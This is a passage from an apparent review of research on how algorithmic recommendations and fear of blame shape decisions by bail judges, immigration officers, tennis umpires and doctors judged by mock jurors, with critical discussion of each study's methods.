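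The algorithm did not tell the caseworkers what to do, so they could not protect themselves by following its advice. Arni and Körtner contrast this with the situation McLaughlin and Spiess describe, where people can point to a recommended action. If an aid recommends releasing a patient who later comes back, the doctor can partly defend the decision by citing the recommendation. An aid that instead predicts a two-day recovery gives the hospital a standard for judging the doctor.

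The random assignment is good evidence that the predictions changed what caseworkers did, but the pattern only suggests that fear of blame was the reason. Arni and Körtner tested a simpler explanation, that caseworkers always favour easy cases, and found that without predictions they did not give more attention to people they expected to find work quickly. But seeing a prediction that matched their own hopes may have persuaded caseworkers that a little more effort would help. An employment service could distinguish between fear of blame and this encouragement by showing caseworkers every prediction and hiding a random half of them from supervisors.

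## Bail judges and tennis umpires under public scrutiny

Bernstein's radiologists knew that no patient would sue them, and no bank read the house valuations in Aghazadeh's experiment. But judges and umpires can face real blame for their mistakes, often in public. Researchers cannot randomly assign judges to face angry voters, so they look for natural experiments, in which a new law or an election affects some people but not others. These comparisons work only if the two groups would otherwise have behaved alike, and a reform usually changes several things at once.

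Bail decisions are also hard to mark as right or wrong. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have been harmless outside. Judges therefore have much more to fear from releasing defendants than from jailing them. Researchers cannot count judges' commission errors as Skitka counted the students', and can measure only how far judges' decisions move towards a recommendation.

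### Kentucky's recommendation against money bail

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer, who worked for the court, described the case to a judge by telephone. The judge decided in a few minutes whether the defendant had to put up money to be released.

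Before the call, the officer had answered 12 yes-or-no questions to predict whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Another pending case added 7 points, for example, and earlier misdemeanour convictions added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk. Officers told judges the risk level but not the score.

On 8 June 2011, a law intended to reduce the jail population took effect. It recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation about those at high risk. Officers still calculated the scores the same way. A judge could reject the recommendation just by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". The recommendation was a big change from existing practice, because about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been forgoing money bail in only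 about a third of cases.

Albright used the law to test two theories. If recommendations affect judges only by improving their predictions, this one should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn the risk level. But if a recommendation reduces the blame judges face for mistakes, as in the blame models, judges should have required money bail less often from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and no less often from high-risk ones. A judge could forgo bail only because a mistake would now bring less blame, while still thinking the defendant just as likely to commit misconduct as before.

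Albright's first method (differences-in-differences) compares how decisions changed in low-risk and moderate-risk cases with how they changed in high-risk cases over the same months. Anything that made judges more lenient towards everybody would affect both groups and so cancel out. In the cases with the new recommendation, judges became about 15 percentage points more likely to forgo money bail, a relative increase of about 50% from the 31% rate before the law. There was no similar increase in high-risk cases.

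The second method, differences-in-discontinuities, concentrates on marginal cases. Defendants with 13 points and those with 14 are about equally risky, but only those with 13 received the recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to forgo money bail just below this cut-off than just above it. Some of that gap must have had other causes, because the label also changed from "moderate" to "high" at 14 points, and defendants above the cut-off more often had felony convictions. But both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges forwent money bail for 16% of defendants with 14 points, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

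### Why 50% is an upper bound

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. A judge who had never asked for the risk level before June 2011 now received it along with the recommendation, so the 50% increase may include the effects of both.

Albright estimated how often judges had already used the risk levels by looking at the cut-off between low and moderate risk. Defendants on both sides of it had no recommendation before the law and the same one afterwards, so only the label differed. The gap in leniency at this cut-off was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. If the label mattered equally to all judges, they were using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

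The 6.2 points at the higher cut-off therefore include the effect of the label in the other 20% of cases. If L is the full effect of calling a defendant "moderate" instead of "high" risk, then

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × L.

The 6.5-point gap before the law was 80% of L plus any effect of the felony convictions, so L is at most 8.1 points. The recommendation's own effect is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30 to 40% of the 16% baseline.

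The 50% figure is an average for all defendants at low or moderate risk, while the 30 to 40% figure covers only those near the cut-off, whose uncorrected figure was 40%. Albright could not make the same correction for the larger group, so its 50% is an upper bound. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article that used an earlier version of the study, gives 50% for defendants near the cut-off as well.

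The range of 30 to 40% is also less precise than it looks, because it treats the 80% as exact when that estimate depends on less than three months of decisions before the law. If judges had really used the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the recommendation's effect anywhere from about zero to 6.2 points.

Another of Albright's checks is more convincing. About 7% of cases involved a misdemeanour and a defendant with no risk factors. Judges can see without an algorithm that such a defendant is low risk, so the label should have added almost no information. Better predictions can therefore hardly explain why judges became about 15 percentage points more likely to forgo money bail in these cases as well, up from 66%.

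Even after the law, Kentucky judges required money bail in about half of the cases where the recommendation was against it. Kentucky is not unusual in this. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15% of judges follow recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% follow them more than 70% of the time.

### Did the judges fear less blame?

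Albright observed the judges' decisions but not their reasons. The court records do not show how much blame a judge expected, or whether anyone later accepted the recommendation as an excuse. Albright's evidence on blame is anecdotal. In New York, for example, judges said in court that they had released people only "because the law forced them to". In Milwaukee, a man given low bail went on to kill, and people called for a district attorney's removal partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

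Judges could have followed the recommendation for other reasons. It may have worked as a default, the option people choose when they have no strong reason to choose another. A judge with a few minutes for each call could accept it without comment but had to give a reason, however short, for rejecting it.

The judges may also have been obeying the legislature. A judge who thinks elected lawmakers are entitled to set bail policy would follow their recommendation even without fearing blame. The New York anecdote fits this explanation at least as well as it fits Albright's. If the judges were obeying the legislature, the algorithm mattered only because it sorted defendants into the groups named in the law, and a printed guideline might have had the same effect.

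Judges' predictions could also have played a part. Judges knew that a defendant was at "moderate" risk, but not what chance of misconduct that meant. They might have taken the recommendation as a sign that moderate-risk defendants were safer than they had thought. This would not explain the greater leniency towards people with no risk factors, but it could explain some of the effect near the cut-off.

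In a newer abstract, Albright writes more cautiously that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", and does not mention liability. That wording could cover both the effort of departing from a default and the fear of blame. If fear of blame is the main reason recommendations influence judges, they should have the most influence when judges have the most to fear from the public.

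### Judges facing an election

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who had to win competitive partisan elections. Using data on 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019, they compared 17 judges who faced re-election in 2017 with 38 who did not. The comparison is fairly good because the two groups heard similar cases and the election timing did not depend on the defendants, though 17 judges is a small number.

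An algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases. Over the whole period, judges released 67% of the defendants it recommended detaining and 88% of those it recommended releasing. Just before the election, the judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

The judges' brief change of behaviour resembles Tetlock's "elastic-band shifts" towards an audience whose views are known. It is less clear that they were deferring to the algorithm. A judge who fears a campaign advertisement about a released defendant might become harsher, starting with the defendants who have the longest records. Those are mostly the defendants an algorithm would recommend for detention, so the judge would appear to follow the algorithm more often even without looking at its recommendations.

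The cases where the algorithm recommended release provide a partial test. Judges who wanted the algorithm's protection from blame should have followed these recommendations more often before the election too, and judges who had become more severe should have followed them less often. But McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts that people defer most to advice to be cautious, so a judge might use the algorithm as an excuse for detaining people but not trust it as an excuse for releasing them.

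A comparison at the algorithm's cut-off, like Albright's, would better distinguish deference to the recommendation from general severity. If judges were deferring, they should have become more severe just before the election towards defendants barely above the cut-off for detention, but not towards nearly identical defendants barely below it. General severity would affect both groups. Without such a comparison, severity explains the result at least as well as deference does.

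The rates at which defendants missed court or were arrested again before trial changed little. Angelova and colleagues conclude that more public scrutiny, at least from elections of this kind, will not make judges use algorithms more effectively. An earlier study by the same researchers, summarised in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, found that only a small fraction of judges outperformed the algorithm, so most seemed to have room to improve.

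However, the data may be too limited to reveal a small improvement. Suppose judges detained an additional tenth of the high-risk defendants, who make up a fifth of all defendants, and a third of those extra detainees would otherwise have committed misconduct. The overall misconduct rate would fall by only about 0.7 percentage points. Figures in Angelova and colleagues' appendix imply that the judges seeking re-election heard fewer than 900 cases per quarter on average, too few to distinguish such a small change from chance variation. The result rules out a large gain in safety, but some of the extra detentions may have prevented crimes.

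### Officers who answer to a supervisor

Immigration officers in the United States also decide whether to detain people, but they answer to supervisors instead of voters. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied a change Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made to its risk-assessment software on 5 June 2017. Before the change, the software could recommend release or detention, or refer the case to a supervisor. Afterwards, it could no longer recommend release, referred two-thirds fewer cases, and recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

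Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The software now recommended detention much more often, but officers rejected those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone.

Before the change, officers had rejected well over half of the recommendations to release people but almost none of the recommendations to detain them. Officers who deferred defensively would show this pattern if releasing the wrong person were the only mistake that got them into trouble. But officers who favoured detention, or who knew that the agency did, would have made the same choices. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain why they almost never rejected advice to detain, whereas even judges often reject it.

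ICE changed the risk scores as well as the recommendations, and Hausman could not tell how much each contributed to the fall in releases. Kentucky kept the same formula for its scores, so Albright's study is better evidence on the effect of recommendations, even though some judges had not been using the scores.

### Tennis umpires whom a machine can overrule

Mistaken calls are easier to identify in tennis. The ball lands either in or out, and the Hawk-Eye camera system records where it landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm according to its makers. From 2006, players at many professional tournaments could challenge a call. A large screen then showed the ball's path to the whole stadium, and if the umpires had been wrong, Hawk-Eye's result replaced their call.

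Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared 109 men's matches without these challenges and 589 with them in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in both groups of matches, so the researchers could check every call, including unchallenged ones. The umpires made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's ruling, so they could not defer to it. The study therefore shows how people respond to the risk of public correction, but does not measure automation bias.

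The table shows mistakes per 100 calls on balls that landed within 100 mm of a line, before adjustment for differences between matches.

| Umpires' mistake | Without challenges | With challenges | Remaining after successful challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called "in" when the ball was out | 5.61 | 6.19 | 4.10 |
| Called "out" when the ball was in | 8.28 | 6.27 | 4.92 |
| Total | 13.89 | 12.46 | 9.02 |

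Umpires' own mistakes fell by 1.4 per 100 calls. After Almog and colleagues adjusted for ball speed, tournament stage and similar differences, the fall was 1.1, or about 8%, and could easily have been due to chance. There is no sign that umpires became careless because the machine would correct them.

The kind of mistake changed more than the number. On balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. On balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Umpires became more willing to call any very close ball in. If anything, they became slightly worse at telling in from out at this distance, because their "in" calls rose about twice as much on balls that were out as on balls that were in.

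Almog and colleagues suggest that umpires wanted to avoid arguments. If a player successfully challenges an "in" call during a rally, the point is normally over. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and one of the players may well object. Umpires do not seem to have been avoiding public correction itself, because they moved towards mistaken "in" calls, 34% of which were corrected by successful challenges, compared with 22% of mistaken "out" calls.

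Umpires may also have been learning from their mistakes. Before players could challenge calls, umpires made more mistaken "out" calls than mistaken "in" calls, and afterwards the two were almost equal. An umpire who sees on a screen that many of their "out" calls are wrong has a good reason to make fewer of them, even without fear of embarrassment. A senior tennis official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, which makes a change of policy a less likely explanation.

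Umpires' calls within matches give some support to the idea that they disliked the arguments. After a challenge overturned an "out" call, umpires called more close balls in, and after a challenge overturned an "in" call, they called fewer in. The increase was 8.9 percentage points larger than the decrease. Simple learning would not obviously produce that difference, but players chose which calls to challenge, so the evidence is only suggestive.

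The effect also depended on how hard the call was. On balls between 20 and 100 mm from the line, mistakes fell by about 2 percentage points, for both serves and other shots. On serves within 20 mm of the line, which are very fast and hard to judge, mistakes rose by 7.3 percentage points. Perhaps umpires paid more attention when they could see whether the ball was in, and otherwise made the call likely to cause less trouble.

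Tournament organisers did not introduce the challenges at random, and the matches without them came from only seven tournaments. When Almog and colleagues used only events they observed both with and without challenges, the shift towards "in" calls shrank by almost a third and could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). They also cannot tell whether being corrected by a machine matters more than being corrected by another person.

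The umpires' new behaviour can affect whether a review system is worth buying. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful and correcting them costs nothing, the estimated value of challenges is about 32% higher when it accounts for this behaviour than when it assumes umpires carry on as before. But if a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, accounting for the behaviour lowers the estimate.

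Major League Baseball introduced similar challenges in 2026. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) describes how the batter, pitcher or catcher can ask for a review of a ball or strike call, and how the machine's ruling appears publicly before the call stands or changes. Almog and colleagues report that early studies found that umpires briefly change how they judge borderline pitches after the machine overturns a call, and that their standard can shift within a game when one side's challenges put more pressure on them than the other's.

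## Mock jurors judging doctors who follow or override AI

Albright could not find out whether Kentucky's judges expected less blame when they followed a recommendation. In studies of doctors, researchers can ask the people who might blame them. Some doctors fear being sued if they contradict an AI system and turn out to be wrong, while others don't expect agreeing with it to protect them. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died, the doctor would still be at fault.

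Real verdicts on medical AI are too rare to study, and most malpractice claims settle in private. Researchers therefore use vignette experiments, in which they randomly assign readers to judge different versions of a short written case. Readers who act as jurors are called mock jurors.

### Early studies of doctors who used computer aids

Long before today's AI, psychologists found that people thought less of doctors who used a computer to help with diagnosis. In the four experiments of *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007), students, patients in a clinic's waiting room and medical students read about a doctor who diagnosed a patient either alone or with a computer aid. They always rated the unaided doctor highest for diagnostic ability, even when the aid came from a prestigious medical centre. *Why Do Patients Derogate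 Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (Shaffer, Probst and colleagues, 2013) found no such penalty for a doctor who consulted an expert colleague, so the objection seems to have been to the computer rather than to taking advice.

These results are old and concern older software, but recent studies of AI show the same attitude. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors. A doctor who used AI to choose treatments scored 3.58 out of 5 for competence, compared with 3.85 when the advertisement did not mention AI, a small difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Clinicians were much harsher when Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 of them to rate a colleague's clinical skill from 1 to 7 in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in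 medical decision-making*. The average rating was 5.93 for a doctor who worked without AI, 4.99 for one who used it to verify a decision, and 3.79 for one who used it as the main tool.

A patient who thinks good doctors don't need a computer might still blame one who ignored a computer's advice. In *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo and Pezzo, 2006), 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about diagnoses that had turned out badly. They judged a doctor who followed an aid to be less at fault than one who had no aid. A doctor who defied the aid was judged about as much at fault as one who had none. The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates, but they accurately predicted the undergraduates' judgments.

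Arkes and colleagues then sent a DVD of a realistic malpractice trial to 1,000 Americans eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable answers, according to their 2006 conference summary, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* The doctor in the film had to decide whether a patient with possible appendicitis needed an operation. The film's eight versions varied the patient's symptoms, the doctor's decision and whether the doctor had used a scoring aid.

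The summary reported that jurors more often found against a doctor who ignored the aid's advice to operate. The full article, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), reported instead that using an aid had no influence on the verdict, which depended on whether the decision suited the symptoms. In both accounts, jurors who found against the doctor wanted a harsher punishment if the doctor had defied the aid. Only 249 jurors found against the doctor, and the version of the film they saw may have affected which kinds of juror did so, so this comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one.

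Pezzo, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, found that readers did not rate a doctor lower for leaving an available aid unused, but gave low ratings to one who consulted it and ignored its advice. If real jurors think the same way, a doctor who fears blame has a reason not to consult the aid.

### Standard and nonstandard chemotherapy

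Legal scholars worried that doctors who accepted an AI's advice to use an unusual treatment could face greater liability, because the law has traditionally protected doctors who do what other doctors do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this concern in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, using a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults.

Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard one of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Rejecting the standard dose meant giving nonstandard care, and vice versa. The treatment harmed the patient in all four versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same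 decision, so a higher rating means less liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

| Who judged | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
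|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults (2020) | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

Tobia and colleagues concluded that people give doctors credit both for following the AI and for providing standard care. In the 2020 ratings, a doctor who rejected standard advice did neither and scored 3.87. Following the AI added 1.22 points (5.09 − 3.87), and providing standard care added 0.68 (4.55 − 3.87). Together they bring the score to 5.77, exactly the rating of a doctor who did both by accepting standard advice.

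So when the AI recommends standard care, jurors credit a doctor who accepts the advice both for providing standard care and for following the AI, while a doctor who rejects it gets neither credit. When the AI recommends something unusual, the doctor can get only one of the two. Rejecting the advice then adds 0.68 points for standard care but gives up 1.22 for following the AI, so falling back on normal practice did not protect the doctor.

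Tobia and colleagues found little sign that participants had split into two camps, one caring only about the AI and the other only about standard care, which could have produced the same averages. The ratings clustered around a single peak in each version, and 77% of participants rated the importance of both considerations at or above the midpoint of the scale.

Hindsight may partly explain why participants judged doctors more favorably for following the AI. Every patient came to harm, so whenever the doctor rejected the AI's advice, the advice appeared to have been right. Participants may have been reacting to the fact that the warning proved correct rather than to the doctor's decision to reject it. In practice, the doctor faces the same problem under either explanation, because a lawsuit also begins after the patient has been harmed.

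In 2020, the researchers excluded 693 people for failing questions about the story. They kept 401 people who read about a doctor accepting standard advice, but only 284 who read about one rejecting nonstandard advice. The uneven exclusions probably matter little, because the results held when the researchers put the excluded people back in.

The differences shrank in the repeat among American adults, where following the AI made a difference of only 0.42 points and providing standard care 0.29. Accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice no longer differed significantly. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to follow AI would grow as its use became more common, but the newer figures suggest the opposite. However, the question had also changed. The later participants had to imagine sitting on a jury, and judged what "reasonably careful" practitioners could have done.

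The German doctors' views matter because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. The doctors were more lenient than lay people in every version, and they rated a doctor who accepted nonstandard advice as highly as one who accepted standard advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that German doctors, like the lay participants, value both standard care and following the AI. But the effect of standard care was not statistically significant among the doctors, so a simple preference for following the AI fits the data at least as well. The sample of doctors was small and came from four university hospitals.

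### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

In the chemotherapy experiments, mock jurors judged a doctor's mistake more favorably when the doctor had followed the AI than when the doctor had overridden it. The experiments had no condition without AI, so they can't show whether following the AI reduces blame or overriding it adds to blame.

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues included that comparison in a 2025 experiment with 1,334 people. Bernstein also led the study of radiologists who believed that an AI's output would be saved or deleted. Each participant in the 2025 experiment read one version of one of two cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a cancer in the chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted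 as siding with the plaintiff, the patient or family.

Each case had five versions. One did not mention AI. In two, an AI system had also missed the abnormality, and in two it had found it. One version of each pair included an error rate. The researchers put the false omission rate, the share of scans called normal by the AI that contain an abnormality, at 1%. They put the false discovery rate, the share of scans flagged by the AI that contain no abnormality, at 50%. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results.

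| Version | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% false omission rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, 50% false discovery rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors were significantly more likely to side with the plaintiff when the doctor missed a bleed that the AI had found than when there was no AI (p = 0.01). If the AI had also missed the bleed, the difference from having no AI was not significant (p = 0.33). The cancer case showed the same pattern.

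If the share of jurors siding with the plaintiff measures blame, these figures give rough values for the earlier blame model. The extra blame for wrongly overriding an aid, k, is about 0.29 for the brain bleed (72.9/56.3 − 1) and 0.21 for the cancer. The share of blame that moves to the aid, s, is 0.11 for the brain bleed and 0.03 for the cancer, neither clearly different from zero. On these figures, doctors are right to expect more blame for contradicting an AI, and the psychiatrist was right to expect no protection from trusting one. Pezzo and Pezzo found the reverse in 2006, with less fault for following an aid and no extra fault for defying it, but in both studies doctors who were sued fared better if they had agreed with the aid.

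Mock jurors may have reasoned that if an AI found the bleed, it was visible and a competent radiologist should perhaps have seen it, rather than punishing the radiologist for disagreeing with the AI. That inference is sensible, and it would apply even if the radiologist had never heard of the AI. An experimenter could test this explanation with a version in which someone ran the AI only after the patient was harmed. If jurors were just as harsh, the radiologist's decision to override the AI could not be the reason.

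### What an error rate tells a juror

Telling jurors the error rates helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. The proportion siding with the plaintiff fell from half to about a third when the AI had also missed the bleed, and by 24 percentage points when the AI had found it. In the cancer case, the proportion fell by only 6 or 7 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

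In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. But participants could also have used the AI's error rates as evidence. If an AI is wrong about only 1 in 100 of the scans it calls normal, its reading is strong evidence that a scan is normal, so a radiologist who agreed with it looks sensible. An alarm is easier to dismiss when half of the AI's alarms are false.

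The two explanations make different predictions about a more accurate alarm. If jurors just need reminding that AI is imperfect, telling them that 5% of its alarms are false should still help a radiologist who ignored one, but if they use the figure as evidence, it should hurt the radiologist's defense. The experiment used only one value for each rate, so it can't show which explanation is right.

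A 50% false discovery rate probably should not reassure anyone either, because it means that half the patients the AI flags do have a bleed. A radiologist who knew that had a strong reason to look at the scan again carefully, and a good lawyer for the patient would point this out.

### One reading or two

Bernstein's group used a brain bleed case again in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In the case, a 50-year-old came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors wanted to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make bleeding worse, so they first ordered a CT scan to rule out a bleed. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. The radiologist reported no bleeding, and the patient received the drug and suffered permanent brain damage as a result.

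In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the 282 participants each read one of two versions. In the single-read version, the radiologist interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's output. In the double-read version, the radiologist interpreted the scan first without the AI, then again with the AI's output, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

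After a single reading, 106 of 142 mock jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after a double reading, a difference of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). Double reading lowered the figure to about the level the earlier experiment found without AI, although that comparison is between separate groups of people.

The outcome was identical in both versions, so jurors seem to have been judging the process. The double-read radiologist both looked twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, and the experiment did not separate the effects of the two. Jurors may also have concluded that a bleed missed twice must have been hard to see. In this case the radiologist had disagreed with the AI, which rules out the suggestion in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that a single reading looks like passive deference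 to the machine.

Bernstein and colleagues expect double reading to reduce automation bias too, but mock jurors' verdicts are not evidence that it does. Double reading takes longer, and a radiologist who has recorded an opinion may start defending it, as Tetlock's participants did. The experiment also didn't include a case in which the AI missed the bleed, so nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist who had agreed with the AI.

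### What written cases leave out

The participants were members of the public who read a short summary. Real jurors would see the scan and hear an expert for each side, and the experts might well disagree about how much weight the AI deserved. A lawyer could also ask whether the radiologist's first reading had taken two minutes or five seconds, whereas the mock jurors had to accept that it was a proper reading.

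The participants also did not discuss the case with each other. Discussion might correct mistakes, such as a misunderstanding of the error rate, but it could also magnify the effect of the AI. If 56.3% of the public would side with the plaintiff, a randomly chosen jury of 12 has about a 56% chance of starting with a majority for the plaintiff. If 72.9% would, the chance is about 92%. If juries then adopt the view of their initial majority, a 17-point difference in individual opinions could become a 36-point difference in verdicts.

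The radiology cases also all involved missed findings. That is a reasonable starting point, since a 30-year analysis reported in AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* found that 71.3% of radiology claims involved diagnostic errors. But a radiologist who sees an AI's warning has to weigh the risk of dismissing a real bleed against the risk of reporting one that isn't there. A false alarm could deprive a stroke patient of a drug they need, and the mock jurors never judged a doctor who had followed one. If they would blame that doctor much less, the pressure to agree with warnings is greater than these figures suggest. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird argues that this pressure leads to patients having unnecessary scans and tests, which everyone pays for.

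Finally, the patient was harmed in every case. A doctor's risk of losing a case also depends on how likely harm is. For example, a doctor might think the AI's recommended dose has a 30% chance of injuring a patient and the alternative a 10% chance. If the patient is injured, a jury would find against the doctor 40% of the time for accepting the advice and 60% of the time for rejecting it. The overall risk of losing a case is then 12% for accepting and 6% for rejecting, so overriding the AI would be safer for both the doctor and the patient.

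### Perceived liability and the legal standard of care

These experiments measure perceived liability, which is whether lay people think a doctor fell short. Courts are supposed to apply the legal standard of care, and mock jurors in the 2026 experiment read a version of it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that they were told radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. That standard does not mention obeying a computer, and three quarters of the jurors given the single-reading case still found a breach.

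Public opinion has less influence in England, where a judge normally decides such cases without a jury. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, doctors are not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The 1997 case *Bolitho* added that this opinion must have a logical basis. According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, better average accuracy would not be enough under these rules to give a doctor a duty to follow an AI. The system must also be lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence should have endorsed it, and the doctor must be able to understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. Even then, the doctor could depart from the advice by giving a reasoned clinical explanation.

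American juries have more power, and it may be growing. In 2024, the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose legal restatements courts often adopt, moved away from judging doctors mainly by customary practice. Under its new standard, doctors must provide the care that similar clinicians would regard as competent, and a jury can sometimes find the custom itself inadequate. Peters (2024) writes that many states had already abandoned the older test and that others ignored it in practice. Jurors' views on whether a doctor should have followed the AI matter more when jurors have more freedom to decide what competent care is.

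Jurors' opinions can also affect cases that never go to trial. Lawyers negotiate settlements partly by predicting what a jury would do, so a hospital may pay more to settle a case in which the AI found a bleed that the radiologist missed, even if the radiologist met the legal standard of care.

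## Public blame for officials and operators who use algorithms

Judges don't normally fear a lawsuit over a bail or sentencing decision, but newspapers and voters can still blame them for it. Some legal scholars think algorithms change how much blame they get. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Surden (2019) imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can ask why the judge ignored a seemingly precise prediction. Adopting the recommendation is safer because the judge can cite the score as justification. Surden worries that this moves accountability from the judge to the system, and from the public sector to the private companies that build such systems.

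If Surden's argument is right, then in the earlier blame model both s (the share of blame that moves to the aid) and k (the extra blame for wrongly overriding it) are above zero. Albright's explanation of the Kentucky bail decisions relies on the same idea. The argument depends on how other people will react, so researchers can test it by asking them.

### A judge, an algorithm and a dead pedestrian

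*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) uses a story very close to Surden's, although the three researchers did not know of Surden's when they wrote it. A judge sentencing a repeat drunk driver grants probation. The driver later causes another drunk-driving accident, which kills a pedestrian.

In one version, the judge decides alone. In the other six, the judge has a recommendation from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The recommendation is either probation, which the judge follows, or prison, which the judge overrides. Respondents rated how much the judge was to blame from 1 ("none at all") to 10 ("a great deal").

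Ozer and colleagues registered their predictions before analysing any data. They expected a judge who followed the algorithm to get less blame than one who decided alone, and a judge who overrode it to get more. They also expected following the algorithm to reduce blame about as much as following the probation officer, and following both to reduce it most.

The researchers put the story to two samples of Americans, of 923 and 1,842 people, and analysed them together. Blame rose by about 9% of the length of the scale (roughly 0.8 points) when the judge followed the algorithm and by about 6% (roughly 0.5 points) when the judge overrode it. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less for that reason. Advice from the probation officer had similar effects, and the differences between the sources of advice were not significant.

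These results contradict the idea that an algorithm gives a judge an excuse. They slightly support the other half of Surden's argument, since overriding the algorithm did add some blame, but so did overriding a probation officer. Following the algorithm added slightly more blame than overriding it, so in the blame model the threshold for overriding would be just below 0.50, and a judge would have no reason for defensive deference.

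However, the story leaves out the judge's safest choice, sending the driver to prison. Surden's judge may therefore still prefer to follow a recommendation of prison, although a judge who feared releasing the wrong person would favour prison even without an algorithm.

The effects were also small, between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations across the six versions with advice, and the advice did not affect whether respondents would vote for the judge. The versions with advice were worded differently from the one without advice, which may have contributed to the increase in blame.

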